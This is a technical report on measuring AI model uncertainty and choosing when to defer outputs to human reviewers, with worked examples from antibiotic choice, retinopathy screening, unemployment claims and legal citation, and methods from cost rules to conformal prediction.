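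Free-text answers are also difficult to score. The probability of a written answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to get lower values. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. If a model writes "nitrofurantoin" 50 percent of the time and the brand name "Macrobid" 30 percent of the time, it recommends the same drug 80 percent of the time, but neither wording has a probability above 50 percent.

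Training a model to follow instructions makes its token probabilities less trustworthy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six openly available models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.1 points. Presenting the question as a chat, which is how most people use these models, widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

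### Confidence stated in words

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer. If it writes "A, 90 percent", the uncertainty score is 0.10. This works through any vendor's interface, and the model can reason before responding. A related method, called P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". This again requires access to token probabilities.

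In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of eleven models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 59 percent right. Most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

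To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the team asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. Each model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the team compared this with the real probability from US life tables. For the 1-year range, stated confidence averaged 34 percent, while the real probability was 10 percent. For the 20-year range, stated confidence averaged 81 percent, while the real probability was 92 percent.

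Confidence therefore moved in the right direction, but not far enough, so a fixed cut-off would release too many answers from a batch of hard cases and defer too many from a batch of easy ones. Confidence can still rank answers well. Across these questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

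Models also tend to round their stated confidences. In the same test, 91 percent of the confidences from non-reasoning models and 61 percent of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5 percent. A clinic that wants to defer its most uncertain tenth of cases may find that a quarter of them share the value 85 percent, leaving it no basis for choosing among them. Token probabilities rarely tie. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", although a deferral rule should send such replies to a reviewer.

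Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented one of a question's four options as the answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal grades from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with respective differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

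The confidences for the four options of one question should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, their sum averaged 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135 to 243 percent when they appeared as the user's.

The suggested remedy is to paste the model's answer into a user message and ask in that message for the confidence that the answer is correct. For the antibiotic question, the stated confidence might fall from 90 percent to 75. This needs no labelled cases or retraining, and it improved calibration in nearly all the tests.

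Its effect on deferral is less certain. The remedy could also improve the ranking of cases, which a uniform drop in confidence would not do. The models gave some wrong answers up to 60 percent confidence when the answers appeared as their own, but almost none when a user supplied them. However, the researchers supplied all four options in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. A deferral rule scores only the chosen answer, so it may gain less.

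### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so repeated runs on the same question can produce different answers. Suppose ten runs recommend nitrofurantoin six times, trimethoprim three times and ciprofloxacin once. A simple uncertainty score is the share of runs that differ from the most common answer, here 0.40. This score uses only the text of the answers, but it requires running the model ten times.

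Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text by grouping answers that mean the same thing before calculating entropy. Usually, a language model does the grouping by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. Of the six runs that recommend nitrofurantoin, for example, four might use that name and two might write "Macrobid". Counting each wording as a different answer gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the two names changes the shares to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.90. For ten answers, semantic entropy ranges from 0 when they all have the same meaning to 2.30 when they all have different meanings.

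A mistake that every run makes does not raise either score, just as with repeated runs of a classifier. If all ten runs recommend the same wrong drug, both scores are 0.

### Models that return a probability for each option

A decision model takes the context, a question and a list of options, and returns one probability per option without writing any text. For the antibiotic question it might return 0.66, 0.24, 0.07 and 0.03, which gives a score of 0.34.

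| Source of the score | Result for the antibiotic question | Score | Needed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | A has 0.72 of the 0.90 on the letters | 0.20 | token probabilities | 1 |
| Stated confidence | "A, 90 percent" | 0.10 | text only | 1 or 2 |
| Repeated samples | 6 of 10 runs agree | 0.40 | text only | 10 |
| Decision model | A has 0.66 | 0.34 | a model trained for it | 1 |

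With the cut-off of 0.30 from the earlier examples, the recommendation stands under the first two scores and goes to a doctor under the other two. The numbers are invented, so they don't show which score is better. But as with scores A and B, a cut-off chosen for one score can't simply be reused for another.

TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026. Perplexity, Liquid AI, Baseten, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since released their own. Two leaderboards test these models partly or wholly on questions their developers have not seen. Apolinário Passos maintains one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it listed 300 models on 12 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the other.

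In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) describe step by step how they built such a model at the company Fastino Labs. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with 27 billion parameters. The prompt gives each option a one-token code and ends where the answer's code would come. The network then computes one logit for each code, and a softmax over these logits turns them into probabilities.

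Up to this point, the method is the same as reading answer tokens. Two changes make it different. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so it processes option A before it has seen option B. The team removed this restriction from 16 of the 64 layers, which lets the model compare the options but leaves it unable to write text.

They also trained it on whole sets of probabilities from "teacher" models, as well as on correct answers. The loss is

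−0.3 log p(y) + 0.7 KL(q ‖ p),

where y is the correct option, p is the model's distribution over the options, q is the teachers' distribution, and KL measures how far p is from q. One teacher reasons in writing before it answers. If it is less than 80 percent confident without reasoning, q averages its probabilities before and after. Suppose that it gives nitrofurantoin 60 percent at first and 80 percent after reasoning. The new model then learns to give 70 percent straight away.

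The resulting model, GLiDE V1.2, ranked first of 225 on the Hugging Face leaderboard on 22 October. On 15 November it was within 0.1 points of the top score at Artificial Analysis. Allahyar and colleagues used the Hugging Face results to work out what happens when a user accepts only answers above a minimum confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 18.5% |
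| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

With a minimum of 0.8, about 32 of every 100 answers go to a reviewer, and about 15 of those are wrong. Another 3 wrong answers don't reach the reviewer. Nearly half of the reviewer's cases would need correcting, compared with about a quarter in the 2017 retinopathy study, though the tasks are very different. These questions cover many fields, and calibration was worse on questions of knowledge than on questions about language.

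In a more controlled comparison from medicine, Tang and Chen (2026) at the University of Hong Kong trained two versions of the same model on the same images for *OmniMed-Jev*. One version wrote its answers as text, and the other returned a probability for each option. To get probabilities from the text version, they added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer and rescaled the results to sum to 1 across the options.

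On 200 images from ten collections, the decision version had a balanced accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 65 percent for the text version. In three of the four kinds of task, its probabilities were also much closer to the observed frequencies, with a mismatch 9 to 126 times smaller by one measure. In the fourth, counting blood cells, the text version did better. Tang and Chen caution that the decision version also received more training targets per image and had an extra output layer, so the gain may not come from the output format alone. They don't regard the result as evidence that the model is ready for clinics.

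### Law against medicine

In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) directly compare error ranking in medicine and law. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, they trained decision models of three sizes on 13 million Chinese-language questions and tested them on 200,000 medical and 4,300 legal questions, among others. For each field, they ranked the answers by the probability of the most likely option and averaged the selective risk over all coverages. A lower average is better.

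| Parameters | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: average selective risk | Law: accuracy | Law: average selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 88.9% | 1.5% | 67.8% | 13.3% |
| 2 billion | 89.5% | 1.4% | 68.7% | 13.8% |
| 4 billion | 91.2% | 1.1% | 77.2% | 7.6% |

Some of the difference arises because the models make more mistakes in law. If r is the error rate, a random order gives an average selective risk of r, and a perfect order gives r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For the largest model, these values are 8.8 and 0.4 percent in medicine, and 22.8 and 2.8 percent in law. Ranking by the model's score achieves 92 percent of the possible reduction in medicine but only 76 percent in law, so the ranking is worse in law even after allowing for the lower accuracy.

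This may be due more to the training data than to law itself. The models were trained on 3 million medical decisions but only 24,000 legal ones. Doubling the model size from 2 to 4 billion parameters with the same data raised legal accuracy by 8.5 points and nearly halved the average selective risk. Nobody has yet trained a comparable model on equal amounts of medical and legal data.

Yan and Guo recommend that each user set deferral thresholds on labelled data from their own application. One of their experiments shows the risk of borrowing a setting. A single correction fitted to a mixture of questions improved the smallest model's calibration overall, but in medicine the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

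### When a needed fact is missing

The question about the bladder infection leaves out how well the woman's kidneys work. If they work badly, nitrofurantoin is a poor choice because too little of it reaches the urine. Suppose it is the right drug for nine in ten patients who fit the description, and the tenth has weak kidneys and needs a different drug. A model whose stated confidence is 90 percent is then perfectly calibrated. But with a cut-off of 0.30, none of these cases goes to a human reviewer, and one patient in ten gets the wrong drug even though a blood test would have revealed her kidney problem.

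All four scores have this weakness. They measure how strongly the model favours an answer given the text it received, so a model that assumes normal kidneys in all ten runs can still appear certain. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in legal terms. Calibration concerns how sure a model should be on the available evidence, but an official first has to establish whether that evidence is enough to decide.

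They tested this on unemployment insurance with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to its internal guide for officials. In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud.

The team wrote 250 questions, most of them about whether a claimant qualifies. In 56 percent of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for the decision, so the correct output was "inconclusive". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM (Google's tool for answering questions about documents) received the same statutes and guidance. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs. The stronger prompt told the models to check each legal requirement and to output "inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing.

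| System | Plain prompt: complete cases | Plain prompt: facts missing | Stronger prompt: complete cases | Stronger prompt: facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

With the plain prompt, the systems averaged only 15 percent when facts were missing. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68 percent of those cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. One missing fact was harder to notice than several. GPT-5.2 recognised 70 percent of the cases with four facts missing, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognised 7 percent of the cases with one missing.

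The stronger prompt helped, but it made GPT-5.2 withhold decisions on many cases it could have decided. Other prompting techniques shifted the trade-off between deciding too readily and withholding too often, but didn't eliminate it. One of them, self-consistency, takes the consensus of several answers from the model. Adding it to the stronger prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on complete cases from 68 to 85 percent but cut its accuracy on incomplete ones from 90 to 58 percent. The experiment scored only the final outputs, so it doesn't show how well agreement among the answers would rank cases by uncertainty.

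### A checklist of required facts

Afane and colleagues' own method, SPEC, makes three separate calls to Sonnet 4.5. The first call extracts a list of requirements from the statutes, case law and official guide, without assessing the claim. The second compares each requirement with the facts and marks it as satisfied, quoting the relevant passage, or as unaddressed. It also classifies each gap as critical or not. The third reviews both steps and can change their results. If a critical gap remains, the system outputs "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts.

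One example concerns a worker who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The claim qualifies only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it. To judge whether it was unreasonable, the official must consider whether the cut affected everyone in the same class of work, how the employer was doing financially, and whether colleagues accepted it. The case description includes the employer's budget constraints, but not whether others had the same cut or accepted it. A model may still be confident that such a large cut was unreasonable, while a checklist turns each missing fact into a question for the employer.

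SPEC was right on 89 percent of cases overall, and on the same percentage of complete and incomplete cases. When one call did all three steps together, overall accuracy fell to 78 percent.

The method's main advantage for a site without a calibration set is that it takes its standard from the official guide and doesn't need labelled cases to set a cut-off. A clinic could also combine it with an uncertainty score, deferring the antibiotic question if the kidney function result is missing or the score is above the cut-off. The doctor would see from the checklist which test to order.

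Real claims would be a harder test because their files contain vague and conflicting statements, whereas Afane and colleagues made their incomplete cases by deleting facts. They cite a study in which officials sought more facts on 87 percent of claims. If that share of claims were incomplete and SPEC's error rates stayed the same, then out of every 100 claims it would decide about 10 too early and about 12 correctly, so more than four in ten of the decisions it released would lack a needed fact. The systems with the plain prompt would decide about 74 too early.

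The same problem arises in consultations. Afane and colleagues cite MediQ, a simulation in which a model has to gather information from a patient before making a diagnosis. Models performed 11 percent worse when simply told to ask questions than when told to diagnose immediately.

### When the right answer is not among the options

A softmax over the options forces their probabilities to add up to 100 percent, even if every option is wrong. This is a problem in legal research when the search results don't contain the right case to cite. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how often models choose a wrong case in this situation.

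The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick that case's holding, the legal point it decided, from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option for "none of these". For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right answer. The test was run in October 2026 on four decision models and six models that write text.

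| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | text | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | text | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | text | 65.1% | 7.7% |
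| GPT-6 Luna | text | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | text | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | text | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks because it chose "none" readily, but it also rejected a quarter of the passages that did have a correct holding. Its ranking of passages was not especially good. Given one passage with a correct holding and one without, Jev assigned the higher probability of "none" to the one without 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for Perplexity's pplx-decider, which made nearly twice as many wrong picks.

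A user can correct for such habits, because a decision model's probability of "none" can serve as an uncertainty score, and the user can move the cut-off. But decision models still did not do better in every comparison. With the cut-off set so that pplx-decider rejected as many good passages as Gemini did, it recognised 58 percent of the passages without a correct holding, against Gemini's 62 percent. The text models also ran on their lowest reasoning settings and may do better with more reasoning. A "none" option isn't always enough. Demir cites a separate audit in which Jev's confidence could stay high when the input held no information relevant to the answer.

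Du and colleagues (2026), whom Demir also cites, similarly found that most of the decision and language models they tested on medical questions had trouble recognising that the correct answer was missing.

Using two models can help without any cut-off. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one and sent the other passages for review. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all passages and added about 1 percent to the cost. But it sent reviewers 12.7 percent of all passages unnecessarily (the correct holding was there), compared with 3.0 percent for Gemini alone. The method requires a second model, but a law firm could adopt it without labelled cases.

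Stated confidence was little help by default. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding for 60 percent of the passages that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91 percent. Deferring every answer below 90 percent confidence reduced wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by letting a decision model veto answers, but finding a threshold that high requires labelled cases.

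## Choosing the cut-off without a calibration set

The right cut-off depends on how the harm from a wrong output compares with the burden of a review. If the uncertainty score is a calibrated probability, a site can calculate the cut-off from these two quantities with simple arithmetic. Otherwise, it has to find the cut-off another way or settle for controlling the reviewers' workload.

### The cost rule

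Let p be the probability that the model's output on a case is wrong, L the cost of a wrong output and R the cost of a review. Letting the output stand costs Lp on average. Sending the case to a reviewer who is always right costs R. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

p > R / L.

Suppose a wrong decision on a housing benefit claim has a loss of 20, counting the appeal and the hardship, and an officer's review has a loss of 1. The cut-off is then 1/20, or 5 percent. The refused claim from the start of this report had an uncertainty score of 0.08, so letting the refusal stand has an expected loss of 1.6. That is more than the loss from a review, so an officer should review the claim. The 30 percent cut-off used there would make sense only if the loss from an error were no more than about three times the loss from a review.

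Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share e of such cases, a review costs R + Le on average, and the rule becomes

p > R / L + e.

With e at 4 percent, the cut-off rises from 5 to 9 percent. Reviewing the same claim now costs 1.8 on average, more than the 1.6 for letting the output stand, so the refusal goes out without review. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a charge per review in the same way. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the equivalent condition for two models, where the first should pass a case to the second when the expected drop in errors is worth more than the cost of running the second. The value of e has to come from the deferred cases, because they are probably harder than the ones officers usually see.

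Hendrickx and colleagues point out that deferral is worthwhile only if the penalty assigned to a review is smaller than the penalty for an error. With two possible answers, the review penalty must be less than half the error penalty, because the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time.

### When one kind of error is worse

A missed case of retinopathy can lead to a patient losing their sight, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 1, and that the reviewer is always right. If the probability of disease is q, the expected loss is 100q for the output "healthy" and 10(1 − q) for "diseased".

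| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "diseased" | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | healthy |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | review |
| 36% | 36 | 6.4 | 1 | review |
| 95% | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | diseased |

Review has the lowest expected loss when q is between 1 and 90 percent, because both 100q and 10(1 − q) then exceed 1. Doctors have long used a similar rule for ordering tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one and order a further test in between.

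A single cut-off on the highest class probability can't implement this rule. The eyes at 5 and 95 percent in the table both have an uncertainty score of 0.05, but only one needs a review. The clinic needs a separate cut-off for each output. It may accept "healthy" without review if the chance of error is below 1 percent, and "diseased" if the chance of error is below 10 percent.

The costs also affect which answer the model should give if no reviewer is available. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses the standard result that the model should switch from "healthy" to "diseased" when the probability of disease reaches the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. Here that threshold is 10/110, or about 9 percent. A model that picks the more probable answer says "healthy" for an eye with a 36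 percent probability of disease, which has the highest expected cost of the three choices.

Their cost formula also accounts for reviewer error. If a reviewer is wrong on 4 percent of both healthy and diseased eyes, a review costs 1 + 0.04 × (100q + 10(1 − q)), and the range for deferral shrinks from 1–90 percent to about 1.5–63 percent. The upper end falls so far because most eyes there are diseased, and the reviewer will occasionally judge one healthy.

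### What has to be calibrated

The cost rule compares a probability with a cut-off, so the probability needs to be accurate only near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If an output stands whenever its probability is above 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent. A badly calibrated model can therefore follow the rule perfectly if it puts every case on the correct side of the cut-off. In the retinopathy example, though, one cut-off is 1 percent, so the model has to distinguish a disease probability of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent.

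A clinic that defers a fixed quota, such as the most uncertain fifth of its images, needs only a good ranking. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one number (the temperature) before the softmax, can change the uncertainty scores without changing their order. Suppose three images have scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 0.09, 0.17 and 0.33. A clinic with time to review one image still reviews the third, but a clinic with a cut-off of 0.05 goes from deferring one image to deferring all three.

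*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that applying any strictly increasing function to confidence doesn't change accuracy on the selected cases. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, checked this on a network that marks which pixels of a retinal photograph belong to blood vessels. Temperature scaling left the ranking unchanged for two uncertainty scores, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.88 for telling misclassified pixels from correct ones. It also made calibration slightly worse, because the network was already well calibrated.

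This invariance can fail when there are three or more possible answers, because temperature scaling can then change the order of cases. In the two tenancy disputes described earlier, the model's probabilities are 0.55, 0.45 and 0 for the first and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for the second, so it is more confident about the second. At a temperature of 2, the highest probabilities become 0.53 for the first and 0.46 for the second, so it is more confident about the first.

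The other limit is that errors can differ in cost. A clinic with a quota should then review the cases with the highest expected cost rather than the most uncertain ones. With the costs above, calling an eye "healthy" when the probability of disease is 5 percent has an expected cost of 5, while calling one "diseased" when the probability is 60 percent has an expected cost of 4. The clinic should therefore review the first eye before the second, even though the model's output for it is much less uncertain. If the true probability for the first eye is 3 percent, its expected cost falls to 3 and the priority reverses. So a clinic with a quota still needs calibrated probabilities when errors differ in cost.

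### Trusting the model's probabilities

The easiest method is Chow's rule, which calculates the cut-off from the costs and applies it to whatever probabilities the model gives. It needs no data. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

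The problem is worse when errors are costly, because the cut-off then falls in the range where the model is most confident. Suppose a benefits model gives 97 percent confidence to outputs that are right 90 percent of the time. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, the expected cost of error based on the model's confidence is 0.6, so the rule accepts these outputs without review. The actual expected cost is 2, twice that of a review. Overconfidence of this size is common. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, instruction training alone widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 percentage points, more than twice the 5 percent cut-off.

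Allahyar and colleagues add that a model has to be calibrated for the population it is used on. A vendor's calibration chart describes the vendor's test cases, so it supports the cost rule at a hospital only if the hospital's patients are similar to those in the test cases.

### Using the training data twice

A developer with access to the training data can estimate real error rates without setting any cases aside. The developer splits the training cases into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then scores the part left out of its training, so every training case gets an out-of-fold prediction.

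Suppose 1,000 out-of-fold claims have uncertainty scores close to 0.02, and 50 of them are wrong. The real error rate at that score is about 5 percent, so with costs of 20 and 1 the cut-off should be 0.02, not 0.05. The developer then trains the final model on all the cases and applies this cut-off to it.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, worked out what this kind of reuse can guarantee for models that predict a number with a margin of error. The jackknife, an old method, trains one model for each training case, leaving that case out, and records how far the model's prediction for that case is off. For a new case, it puts a margin based on these errors around the prediction of a model trained on all the training cases. Jackknife+ instead puts each error, as a margin, around the new prediction of the model that made it.

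For example, suppose a model predicts retinal thickness, and the leave-one-out errors for nine training patients are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 20 micrometres. For a new patient, all nine leave-one-out models predict 300. With a target of 80 percent, jackknife+ subtracts each error from its model's prediction and takes the second-lowest result, 286. It also adds each error and takes the second-highest result, 314. If doctors treat patients above 320 micrometres, the whole range is below the threshold and the output "no treatment" doesn't need review. If they treat above 310, the range includes the threshold and the case should go to a doctor. The range tends to be wider when the nine models disagree about the new patient.

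For a target of 1 − α, Barber and colleagues prove that the range contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − 2α, which is only 60 percent in the example. They also construct cases in which the probability is about this low, so no better general guarantee is possible. In practice the method usually comes close to the target, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also notes, and it provably does so when leaving out one case barely changes the model's predictions. A more cautious version, jackknife-minmax, guarantees the full 1 − α but usually gives wider ranges than necessary.

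Training one model per case is impossible for a large network. CV+, the version that splits the training cases into K parts, needs only K models. Its guarantee is weaker by at most √(2/n), where n is the number of training cases. With about 35,000 images, as in the 2017 retinopathy study, the difference is less than one percentage point.

These guarantees hold only if the new case and the training cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same population. A patient at a different hospital doesn't meet this condition. The training method must also give the same result whatever order the training cases are in.

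*Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from ranges to other kinds of loss, such as the share of a patient's conditions that the model misses. The method keeps the average loss below a chosen target if the data are split into enough parts. For a loss between 0 and 1, a target of 5 percent requires at least 19 parts and 19 rounds of training. In two simulations, the method gave more precise predictions than setting cases aside for calibration, especially when data were scarce.

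Jackknife+, CV+ and the method of Cohen and colleagues all need predictions from every separately trained model on each new case, so they don't suit a site that runs only one model. A developer who takes only the cut-off from the out-of-fold predictions and applies it to one final model is using something closer to the original jackknife. Barber and colleagues prove that the original jackknife can fail completely, producing ranges that never contain the true value, although their example is contrived because it uses a training method that always does worse with one more case. The single-model version is a sensible estimate, but it has no guarantee.

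### Lung cancer slides, 2022

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) tested cut-offs of this kind on microscope slides from other institutions. Their networks distinguished two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and were trained on 941 slides divided almost evenly between the two. They criticised earlier studies for choosing cut-offs by hand after seeing the scores on the test cases, which nobody can do for future patients.

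Their method cuts each slide into small square tiles and runs each tile through the network 30 times with dropout on. The standard deviation of the 30 results is the tile's uncertainty. The method discards tiles whose uncertainty is above one cut-off, averages the predictions and uncertainties of the rest, and defers the slide if its average uncertainty is above a second cut-off. To set the cut-offs, the team split the training data into five parts and used only out-of-fold predictions.

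The chosen cut-offs maximised Youden's index: the share of wrong outputs above the cut-off, plus the share of right outputs below it, minus 1. The index ignores costs, so missing a tenth of the errors lowers it as much as needlessly reviewing a tenth of the correct outputs. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 10 missed errors count the same as 90 unnecessary reviews. With costs of 20 per missed error and 1 per review, missing those 10 errors would cost 190 more than reviewing them, while the 90 unnecessary reviews would cost 90, so the cost rule would defer more.

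The team then applied the cut-offs unchanged to two outside collections.

| Collection | Patients | Accuracy of ordinary network, all patients | Accuracy with cut-offs, confident outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC (several institutions) | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% |

The rule released 66 to 100 percent of outputs for the CPTAC patients and 71 to 95 percent for the Mayo patients, depending on the size of the training set. For the Mayo patients, that is at least 131 outputs, so the true error rate could be about 2 percent even if none of the released outputs were wrong.

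The gain did not come from deferral alone. The two columns show results from different networks, and the one with cut-offs also excluded uncertain tiles when it classified a slide. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out blurred or healthy tissue. Many of the deferred outputs at the Mayo Clinic were also correct, since the network separated the two cancers with an AUC of 0.94 among them.

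The rule also did well on some much larger changes. The team tested the lung network on 2,456 slides of adenocarcinoma from other organs, such as the breast and colon. An ordinary network classified 76 percent of them correctly. With the cut-offs, 59 percent of outputs stood, and 95 percent of those were correct. But on 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither type, where both possible answers were wrong, the rule still let 862 outputs stand.

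When one cancer was three times as common as the other in the training data, the cut-offs helped if there were at least 200 slides, but at ten to one they didn't help. The largest ten-to-one experiment had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer for training and setting cut-offs, so Dolezal and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance or the small number of slides was the cause.

Dolezal and colleagues used dropout only in the last layers, as the glaucoma study did, but in their study it worked. The rarity of glaucoma is therefore a more likely explanation for the glaucoma study's failure than the position of dropout.

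### Deferring a fixed share

A hospital that can't retrain the model can still set a cut-off using its own unlabelled cases. It can score 500 recent images for uncertainty, find the score that a fifth of them exceed, and use that as the cut-off. About 20 percent of future images will then go to a reviewer, give or take 3 or 4 percentage points for chance, as long as the images stay similar. This works with any score, however badly calibrated, and lets the hospital match the review workload to its staff.

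A fixed review quota doesn't control the error rate. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 images a month and an ophthalmologist reviews the 200 most uncertain. In one month the model makes 100 errors, and 60 of them are among those 200. The other 40 are among the 800 unreviewed images, so selective risk is 5 percent. If a faulty camera doubles the errors to 200 and the ranking still catches 60 percent of them, 80 go unreviewed and selective risk rises to 10 percent. A clinic that resets its cut-off every month to refer 200 images would see no change in the number of referrals, while one that keeps the old cut-off may see a jump that warns it of the problem.

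Maganti compared a fixed cut-off with a quota for deferring pixels within single images. The fixed cut-off, set on four validation photographs, deferred 33 percent of pixels in the test photographs and cut the error rate on the rest by 27 percent. The quota deferred the most uncertain quarter of each photograph and cut the error rate on the rest by 42 percent. The fixed cut-off did worse despite deferring more because the dropout scores varied from photograph to photograph. Maganti notes that a quota wastes reviews on easy photographs and may defer too little on hard ones.

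A clinic can use reviewers' corrections to check whether deferring that share of cases is worth the cost. Singh and colleagues calculate a break-even price per review by dividing the drop in the cost of errors by the number of cases deferred. If reviewing 200 images prevents 60 errors that cost 20 each, the clinic saves 1,200 in error costs, so the break-even price is 6. In the researchers' tests on tabular data, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50, with the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1.

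A good average can hide wasteful reviews, so the clinic should look at the deferred images with the lowest scores. If the ophthalmologist corrects only 1 of the last 50 of these, the error rate is 2 percent, below the 5 percent at which a review is worth its cost, and the clinic is probably deferring too large a share of images. If she corrects 10, the share is too small. A clinic without a calibration set can use these corrections to approach the cost rule gradually, but only if the reviewer is reliable enough for her corrections to count as correct answers.

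| Way of setting the cut-off | Data needed | What it controls | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | none | expected cost, if the probabilities are right | overconfidence |
| Out-of-fold predictions | labelled training data and repeated training | error rate on cases like the training cases | the new site differs |
| Fixed share | unlabelled local cases | reviewers' workload | the error rate can rise unnoticed |
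| Calibration set | labelled local cases | error rate, with a guarantee | too few cases, or later change |

### What a calibration set would add

The guarantees in the last row come from conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. For each calibration case, it records one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It then finds a value that most of these numbers don't exceed. With n cases and a target of 1 − α, this value is the k-th smallest of them, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new case, the set contains every answer for which one minus the model's probability for it is no higher than that value.

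With 19 calibration cases and a target of 90 percent, k is 18. If the 18th smallest number is 0.70, each set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30 percent. The eye with a 36 percent probability of disease gets the set "healthy or diseased", so the case goes to the ophthalmologist. The benefits claim at 92 percent would get only "not eligible", so it would not go to a reviewer.

If the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, at least 90 percent of the prediction sets will contain the correct answer on average, whatever the model. The outputs that aren't deferred can be less accurate than this, because a set with both possible answers always contains the correct one. If half the cases get such a set and are deferred, all the misses fall in the other half, where the error rate (the selective risk) can be 20 percent.

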